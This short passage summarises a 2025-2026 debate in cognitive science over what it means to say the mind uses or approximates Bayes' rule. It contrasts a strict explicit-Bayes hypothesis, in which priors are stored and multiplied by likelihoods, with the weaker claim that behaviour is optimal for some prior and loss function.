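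In 2025 and 2026 the debate has been less about whether people are optimal than about what it means to say that the mind uses or approximates Bayes' rule. Examples are Levy's objections to talk of approximation and Xue and Rahnev's explicit-Bayes hypothesis. According to the strict form of that hypothesis, which Bowers and Davis described, the mind stores priors and multiplies them by likelihoods. Griffiths and colleagues suspected in 2012 that nobody held this strict form. It is easier to refute than the claim that behaviour is optimal for some prior and some loss function.
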